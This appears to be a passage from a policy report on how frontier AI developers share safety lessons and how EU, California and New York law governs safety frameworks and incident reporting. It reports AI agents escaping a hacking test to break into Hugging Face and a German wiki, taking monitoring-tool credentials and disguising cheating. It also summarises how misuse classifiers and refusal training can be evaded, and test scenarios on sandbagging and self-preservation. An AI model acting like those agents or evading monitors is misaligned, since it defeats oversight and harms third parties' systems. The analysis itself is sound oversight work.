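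Companies can fairly blame the lack of accident data for low scores on risk analysis, where even their best clauses combined reach only 39%. Low scores on governance are harder to excuse, because a company doesn't need to know the odds of a catastrophe to appoint an auditor, give a board committee responsibility for AI risk, or promise not to suppress an outside tester's findings. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have used risk committees and auditors for decades, yet the median governance score was 20%. Copying other companies' clauses would have raised it to 75%.

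## The Frontier Model Forum and other ways developers share lessons

Companies can copy each other's published policies, but those policies won't describe a new jailbreak or a test that gave its designers misleading results. Six large developers share some of this less public knowledge through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The membership was the same in June, according to congressional testimony by its executive director, Chris Meserole (2026). It doesn't include xAI, any Chinese developer or Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into.

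### From interviews to reports

The Forum's staff interview safety experts at the member companies and hold workshops with them. In *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, published in July 2024, the Forum said it would also use comments from outside researchers where possible. It recommended testing whole systems as well as the models inside them, wording each question in several ways, and testing under both ordinary use and deliberate attack. It also suggested publishing some test questions and keeping the rest private, so that outsiders could judge a test without future models learning the answers.

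This is sound advice, but an experienced tester would already know most of it. In 2025 the Forum published a more detailed series of technical reports on how to implement a frontier safety framework.

### Three ways to test for a dangerous ability

The first report in the series, *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025), describes three common methods.

| Method | What testers do | Result that suggests low risk |
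|---|---|---|
| Relative capability assessment | Compare the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model | It is weaker than a model already judged safe, or about as capable as one made safe by safeguards it will share |
| Bottleneck assessment | Test for the skills that experts think attackers lack | It can't supply at least one essential skill |
| Threat simulation assessment | Have people attempt a harmless version of a long stretch of an attack, with and without the model | People with the model do no better |

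The Forum suggests choosing the method to suit the model. Comparing scores is usually enough for a model that is well behind the best models. If the scores are inconclusive, testers can look for bottlenecks, and if they find none, they can run a simulation. In practice, developers often run several kinds of test at once.

Comparing scores works only if the earlier model was safe and the benchmarks track the danger. It can also bring back the moving baseline problem if a developer keeps accepting each new model because it scores close to the last one. The Forum adds that a model with mediocre general scores may still need thorough testing if it gains a new ability that could help with laboratory work.

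A simulation doesn't depend on experts having picked the right bottleneck, but it needs enough participants to detect a difference. The Forum pointed out this need in April 2025, but that summer's laboratory trial, which it helped fund, still turned out to be too small to show much.

The Forum advises people who run benchmarks to prompt models in the same way when comparing them, keep test questions out of the training data, and repeat each test with different wording. They should also check whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability, refused to answer or deliberately did badly. The Forum recommends separating the people who assess a model from those who develop it, and deciding who is accountable for acting on the results.

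### What safeguards can't do

The Forum's third report, *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), sorts safeguards into five groups: limiting what a model knows, training it to behave well, detecting and stopping misuse, controlling who has access, and helping the rest of society defend itself. The report is most useful for its frank account of their weaknesses.

Much of the dangerous material that developers might filter out of training data also helps people develop vaccines or defend computer systems. Filtering is also incomplete protection, because a model can sometimes infer the missing material from harmless facts, and a user can supply it in a prompt. Researchers have also tried to make trained models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but a small amount of further training may restore it. If an attacker can retrain a model that was trained to refuse harmful requests, a few dozen harmful examples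 can undo that training.

The Forum also compares several ways to detect misuse:

- Asking a language model whether a conversation is harmful is easy to set up, but expensive at scale. Attackers can get around it by splitting a request into innocent-looking steps or spreading it across accounts.
- A specially trained classifier takes longer to build but usually costs less to run, and it can stop an answer while the model is writing it.
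- A probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, costs very little and may catch a problem that doesn't show in the text. It generally needs retraining for each new model and may miss unfamiliar cases.

Members typically combine several safeguards, and the Forum describes testing them separately and together. Separate tests make it easier to find which safeguard is weak. A joint test would show whether the classifier and monitor protecting Heron, the hypothetical model from the first section, miss the same requests.

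Members' methods differ in ways that affect decisions. Some frameworks call for a set of safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, while others require a second assessment of the risk that remains. Anthropic's old ASL-3 standard was closer to the first approach, and OpenAI's Safeguards Report is closer to the second. A company that lets anyone download its model also needs different protections from one that runs the model on its own servers, where it can monitor every request.

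### The cost of leaving out names

The Forum calls its capability report a "field-wide perspective" and says it doesn't describe any single organisation's methods. In its mitigations report, the Forum names companies when it cites work they had already published, such as Anthropic's classifiers and Meta's Llama Guard. It doesn't name the companies behind the practices that only it could have collected, so readers mainly learn who does what from work that was already public.

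There is a good reason for not naming companies, since an engineer is more likely to admit that a test failed if the admission won't embarrass the company. But when the Forum calls a practice "common", readers can't tell whether all six members follow it or only two. They also can't ask a company why it does something else, or check whether the method worked for the company that used it.

METR, by contrast, listed the companies that had each element when it compared published policies. Readers could see that Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA weren't among the nine with capability thresholds. METR could do this because it used public documents, whereas the Forum depends on its members' cooperation.

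When it introduced the series, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged "significant variation" in how companies carry out their frameworks. It could show more of that variation by publishing counts. For example, saying that four of six members run a threat simulation before a major release would be far more informative than calling the practice "common". With only six members, people might guess which two don't, but that seems a minor drawback.

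### A confidential channel between rivals

In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed an agreement to share more sensitive information with each other. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers flaws in models and their safeguards, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them; and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Before the agreement, the Forum had informally helped notify researchers at other companies about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

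The Forum described the agreement's protections in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Members can use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, such as improving their evaluations or fixing their own systems. A company that learns about a dangerous hacking ability in a rival's model, for example, isn't supposed to use that information to make its own model better at hacking. The Forum also set up legal and technical systems to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

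Outsiders can't check how well these rules work. A commenter on *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out that the full agreement isn't public, so it is unclear whether or how anyone would enforce it.

In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum said members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said they had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve good or harmful purposes. In May the Forum said sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it didn't identify any company, flaw or fix.

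The channel has commercial uses too. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to stop Chinese competitors from extracting results from their models. This is partly a safety matter, because such copying could spread dangerous abilities without the original safeguards. But the companies also had an obvious business reason to cooperate, so this case is weak evidence of whether they would share an embarrassing mistake.

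The summer's break-ins were that kind of mistake. As of 10 September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed no publication about them. The closest was a brief on security practices for AI agents, published on 3 June, more than five weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Members may have discussed the incidents privately. But the people leading OpenAI's response in early July didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May, so they couldn't have warned anyone else about it.

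The Forum's May brief recommends that companies share near misses and other early signs voluntarily, and formally report only more serious incidents to the authorities. It warns that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report. That is probably true, but the recommendation also suits the Forum's members, because regulators might never hear about an early sign like the message board.

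### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, and they published the results simultaneously in August. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that the simulated scenarios covered misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation.

This design appeals mainly because a rival's tests are less likely to share a developer's blind spots. Anthropic said that designing such scenarios involves too many choices for any single team to explore them all, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*.

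None of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved best, while its GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* describes Claude as more cautious and OpenAI's models as more responsive but possibly less accurate.

One set of tests used 13 scenarios from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to see whether models would lie, deliberately underperform or work against their instructions. Models trained to reason at length had both the highest and the lowest rates of such behaviour, so reasoning alone evidently didn't determine how trustworthy a model was.

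These results are more useful for finding problems than for ranking the companies, because the scenarios were deliberately extreme and each company knew its own models and testing tools better than its rival's.

It is hard to identify anything that either company changed as a result. OpenAI said that its newer model, GPT-5, was better at avoiding sycophancy, false statements and misuse. But OpenAI had released GPT-5 about three weeks before the results came out, and had been working on sycophancy since the GPT-4o update that April. The exercise's effect would have been easier to judge if each company had named the findings it meant to act on, and the other had rerun the same tests on that company's next model.

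### Joint testing by government institutes

A government institute can test models from several companies without competing with any of them. In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" and gave OpenAI their findings before it released the model on 5 December.

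OpenAI could therefore still have acted on the findings before the public used o1, which wasn't possible when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models. But the institutes had access for only a limited time. The British institute had the same problem with Astra almost two years later and lacked the time to test whether the model could evade monitoring.

An institute that finds a weakness in one company's model could check whether other companies' models have it too, and tell those companies how to fix it without revealing where it first appeared. The clearest public example of an institute passing on a lesson came from the British institute's own mistake. When agents misbehaved in its hacking test in July 2026, it published what had gone wrong and which models were involved, so developers and other testers could learn from it.

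### Reasons to keep quiet

Companies have good reasons to withhold some lessons. A detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence. A working jailbreak is as useful to attackers as to defenders. The Forum also considers some of its material too sensitive to publish.

Disclosure can also make an honest company look worse than a silent one. After OpenAI's breach, the campaign group Public Citizen said the incident should end "the illusion that voluntary industry initiatives are a substitute for government oversight". That conclusion is reasonable, but a company that wants to avoid regulation might decide it should have said less.

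Competition law is another obstacle, because American antitrust law generally prohibits rivals from agreeing to compete less. Developers can fairly easily defend sharing a jailbreak, which doesn't limit what anyone can build or sell, but agreeing to develop AI more slowly is much riskier legally.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying chatbot subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent other paying subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

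The plaintiffs object to rivals setting the pace themselves. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. It isn't obvious that four executives agreeing in public counts as an agreement in law. But even a weak case could make company lawyers more cautious about safety discussions that have nothing to do with pace.

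Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting.

Guidance from regulators might be enough to let companies share ordinary safety lessons, because they mainly need to know what they can discuss. It would help less if companies wanted to slow development jointly, because the agreement itself is the legal problem.

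### A standards body and the Paris Call

By mid-September, OpenAI had been cooperating on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). The three companies also want to set up a new organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

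Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a standards authority for frontier AI that borrows from FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the Trump administration.

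This could go well beyond the Forum's descriptions of what members do. FINRA can fine and expel firms, and a government regulator oversees it, but the companies haven't said what powers the new authority would have. If it can't penalise members, its standards may be no more binding than the Forum's briefs.

Governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits policymakers, researchers and developers to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems" for serious cyber incidents, failures to control AI and early signs of serious harm. The commitment covers alerts among companies, among governments and between the two groups.

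That commitment is weaker than it sounds. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline for an alert and don't define a serious incident. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The Dutch government lists nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitting the Japanese company Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* reported that the declaration remains open to new signatories, so the list may keep changing. The United States and China didn't sign. Of the Forum's six members, only Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed.

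Hugging Face signed too, so the declaration, unlike the Forum's agreement, could connect OpenAI with the company its models attacked. Such a connection might have helped in July, when Hugging Face announced on the 16th that AI agents had broken in but OpenAI didn't link the attack to its own models until the 20th. If an alert had required every developer to search its records immediately, OpenAI might have found the link several days earlier.

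### Has a shared lesson changed another company's practice?

The best evidence that developers learn from each other comes from public disclosure. Two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests. It found three break-ins it had missed, and then tightened its rules for testing partners.

OpenAI gave its account in pieces over the following weeks, including statements, a conference talk and a technical report that MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026) puts at 38 pages. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* complained that the public wasn't getting a single, definitive account. But Anthropic could start its search without one, because it needed to know only that models had escaped from a hacking test.

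The Forum has much less to show in public, and one case suggests that even its own members don't always put good advice into practice. In June 2025, the Forum described logs as a valuable and cost-effective way to find patterns that live monitoring misses. At the time, the biology classifiers and the related logging were both turned off on Anthropic's contractor platforms, and they stayed off until April 2026. Anthropic surely knew that logs were useful, but it hadn't checked whether logging was on everywhere.

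The Forum could provide better evidence of whether sharing helps by publishing annual totals for checks run, weaknesses found and weaknesses fixed, without naming anyone. Suppose one member shares 20 jailbreaks with each of the other five, which gives them 100 checks to run. If 30 checks reveal a weakness and the companies fix 27 of those weaknesses within a week, the sharing has clearly helped. If only two checks reveal a weakness, members may be passing on attacks that the others have already blocked.

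## When company practice became law

Developers can choose what to share through the Frontier Model Forum, but the European Union and California now require them to publish some of their safety practices and to report serious incidents. New York will follow in January 2027. All three based their rules largely on the frameworks that companies had been writing voluntarily since 2023.

### The EU's law and its voluntary Code

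Europe's binding law is the AI Act, whose Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this category. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them starting a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

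The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, written by independent experts, is one way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list, so it has to show compliance another way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), who drafted the safety chapter, write in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that even following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

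Under that chapter, a company writes a framework that sets out its risk tiers, the safeguards for each tier and how it decides that a risk is acceptable. It also estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached. The company gives an unredacted copy of the framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It assesses each model fully before release. It publishes only summaries of the framework and the model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

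The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm. A company has two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. These periods start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks, and sends a final report with a root-cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

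### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. With each new model, it must also publish a transparency report or a system card containing the same information. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident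 could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Most importantly, a large developer must now follow the framework it publishes. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. Companies still write their own frameworks and can change them, but they must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. SaferAI found in 2025 that Google DeepMind and xAI had weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification, which would be harder to do now.

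Late in the bill's passage, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has duties under it yet. The frameworks and transparency reports it requires are nearly identical to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical, but the wording of the two laws differs. California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. New York might therefore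 expect more from a company with a vague framework.

New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the law. Large developers will pay the office's costs and file a statement every two years identifying themselves and their main owners. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so the law could become stricter without a new vote.

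| | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
| What the public sees | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary | Framework, and a report with each new model | As in California |
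| What must be reported | Serious harm to people, property, the environment or rights; disrupted infrastructure; serious cyber breaches | Deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by models | As in California |
| Deadline | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same cases |
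| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In December 2026 | In force; fines possible since August | In force | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

The penalties differ enormously in size. If the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from the first section, had a turnover of €10 billion, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of that, or €300 million. California could seek $1 million for each violation. A company that size would probably worry more about the publicity than the money.

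### A legal document beside the company's own

Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded by writing a second framework. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. It was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. Both companies kept their older policies. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a "voluntary safety policy", which can go beyond the law or differ from it.

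The legal documents cover more kinds of danger than the companies' own policies. Anthropic says the thresholds in its policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Its compliance framework adds cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation.

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers harmful manipulation, one of four risks that signatories of the EU Code must always assess. OpenAI sets no risk tiers for manipulation, calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release. It covers loss of control in more detail, with three tiers. A model reaches the second tier if it broadly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning.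 The Preparedness Framework, by contrast, treats deliberately doing badly on a test only as a research category.

OpenAI's legal framework also sets a far lower bar for severe harm than its Preparedness Framework. Like California's law, it includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Despite this lower bar, its second and third tiers for cyber and biological risk closely match the old "High" and "Critical" levels.

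The legal version leaves out OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model. In it, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI has named this version as its framework under SB 53, so breaking the promise to halt probably wouldn't count as failing to comply with that framework.

Anthropic has a fair reason to keep two documents. It revises its policy often, and its lawyers might remove the more ambitious goals if each carried a penalty. But having two documents also lets a company put its boldest promises in the one California can't easily enforce.

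SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, wherever the developer makes them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on biology classifiers that weren't running everywhere. The company didn't know about the gap, so the exception might well protect it, but a court could still ask whether it was reasonable not to have checked.

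### Did the law change what companies do?

The publishing rules mostly recorded existing practice. California's lawmakers wrote in the bill that the major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough. Anthropic said the law formalised practices that responsible developers already followed, and was valuable because it would stop companies from quietly abandoning them later. This is a real benefit, but it doesn't extend to the promises to pause that companies have been abandoning, because none of the three laws requires a developer to make one.

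The EU Code requires more than companies had been doing. Signatories must give someone responsibility for checking that risk management works, supported by an internal audit function or something equivalent. More than half of the frameworks that SaferAI scored had nothing on internal audit. Signatories must also forecast when they will reach the next risk tier. Such forecasts are unusual, and OpenAI's public framework contains none, though it is only a summary of what the company must give the AI Office.

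METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how much of a modern framework comes from the law. It is a template for an imaginary developer, with each passage marked as coming from the EU rules, SB 53 or neither. The Code was its main source. METR warned that it didn't think the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

It is harder to show that the laws have changed anything beyond the documents. Anthropic's contractor gap stayed open for more than three months after SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI's agents were misbehaving in tests by May 2026, when both the Californian and European duties applied. These cases don't show that the rules are useless, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. From 2027, California must publish anonymised totals each year of the incidents it reviews, which should at least show how often companies use the new reporting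 channel.

### The OECD's voluntary collection

A voluntary international scheme covers similar topics. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for advanced AI through the Hiroshima Process. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting system for the code in February 2025. Participating organisations answer questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, secure their systems, govern themselves and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes their answers.

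Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as much smaller companies and several large Japanese ones. This is a broader group than the Frontier Model Forum's members. Readers can see which organisation gave each answer. The OECD found that larger companies tended to have more elaborate methods for testing their models.

Companies write the answers themselves and face no penalty for giving a poor answer or none. The questions are mostly about regular practice, so the answers might not reveal a particular failure. It is hard to tell whether taking part changes anything, especially as few participants systematically check what their controls achieve. A company can also use one practice to satisfy several schemes without doing anything new. On its transparency page, for example, Anthropic links the Hiroshima code to dozens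 of practices, from testing before release to its bug bounty, and many of the same practices to the promises it made in Seoul.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face breach?

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the incident rules because its main cause was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The EU Code clearly covers the event as a serious cybersecurity breach, so the five-day deadline applied. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on 20 July 2026, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) says that OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the breach.

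The model fits California's SB 53 more easily than the breach does. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not anyone outside the company can use it, and the state's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. But most kinds of reportable incident require a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, and the breach caused none of these.

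The one remaining category is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents took credentials for a monitoring tool and tried to make their cheating look legitimate. The category excludes behaviour in a test designed to elicit it, but OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The behaviour must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and lawyers could dispute whether it did. New York uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline wouldn't apply if the breach didn't qualify.

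None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI act on what one of its teams saw in May. They start when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to suspect one, so a company that overlooks the signs gets more time. Samwald and colleagues wrote that signatories should keep records before any incident, because information about the run-up is often scattered and may be lost by the time a company notices. They also ask for incident reports to include any related pattern of near misses. This might eventually bring a sighting like the one in May to the regulator's attention, but only after something worse had happened.

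### A model that never reached the market

In Europe, it is unclear whether the AI Act covers such a model. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to developers of models already on the market.

A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), reaches a similar view from the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. A company that only uses a model internally may therefore not count as its provider.

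Several points count against this reading:

- GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack, and OpenAI was already selling it. The Code covers incidents that a company's model led to "directly or indirectly", so Sol's smaller part may be enough.
- The Code's duties run through a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. METR quotes Commission guidelines under which that lifecycle begins with the main pretraining run and includes everything the developer later builds from it. If the research model came from the same run as a released one, the two might legally be one model.
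- Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. But the Act means deliberate trials outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape fits this exception poorly.

The second point wouldn't help with a research model that had its own pretraining run and never went on sale. The Code can't fix that, because it is a way of complying with the Act and can't extend it to models the Act doesn't already cover. A signatory that didn't disclose such a model might be breaking a promise, but not the law.

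Herbosch and Bastians conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. That seems right, because the strongest argument for a duty to report is that a released model happened to be involved, which has little to do with how dangerous the attack was.

Küsters notes that the gap comes from the law's design, since developers run their most demanding tests before release. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones. The Commission could also clarify the rules through the Code or new guidance, which would be quicker than amending the Act.

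### What the Commission has said

The Commission doesn't appear to have answered the legal question publicly, but it is asking companies about their tests. On 14 October 2026 its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Office had asked companies for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

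Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The requests suggest that the AI Office thinks it has some authority over testing, but they don't establish that it does. Either company could still rely on the research exemption if the Commission tried to fine it. The attack by OpenAI's agents also took place three weeks before the Commission's power to impose fines began.

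The Commission's handling of other OpenAI incidents hasn't made the rules much clearer. In September, a spokesperson said OpenAI hadn't filed a formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* noted that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

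OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki that its agents had taken over. The Commission wouldn't say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the standard of "without undue delay". The agents stole nothing and caused no measurable harm, so it's unclear which of the Code's deadlines applied. A duty to report any unauthorised entry or change would cover both the wiki and Hugging Face cases, whichever model was responsible.

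### Using consumer law

American authorities have acted without waiting for new AI laws. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the Hugging Face breach, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena a few weeks later, The Next Web reported.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces national consumer protection law, began its own inquiry that summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

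The FTC is using its existing power to examine unfair or deceptive business practices, so it doesn't need to decide whether a model is "frontier" or has been released. It can ask whether a company misled customers about its safeguards, which could make even a voluntary safety policy legally risky to break. The inquiry isn't a finding that either company misled customers. Consumer law fits some failures better than others. A customer who relied on a false safety claim has an obvious complaint, but Hugging Face's problem was that OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, regardless of what OpenAI had told its customers.
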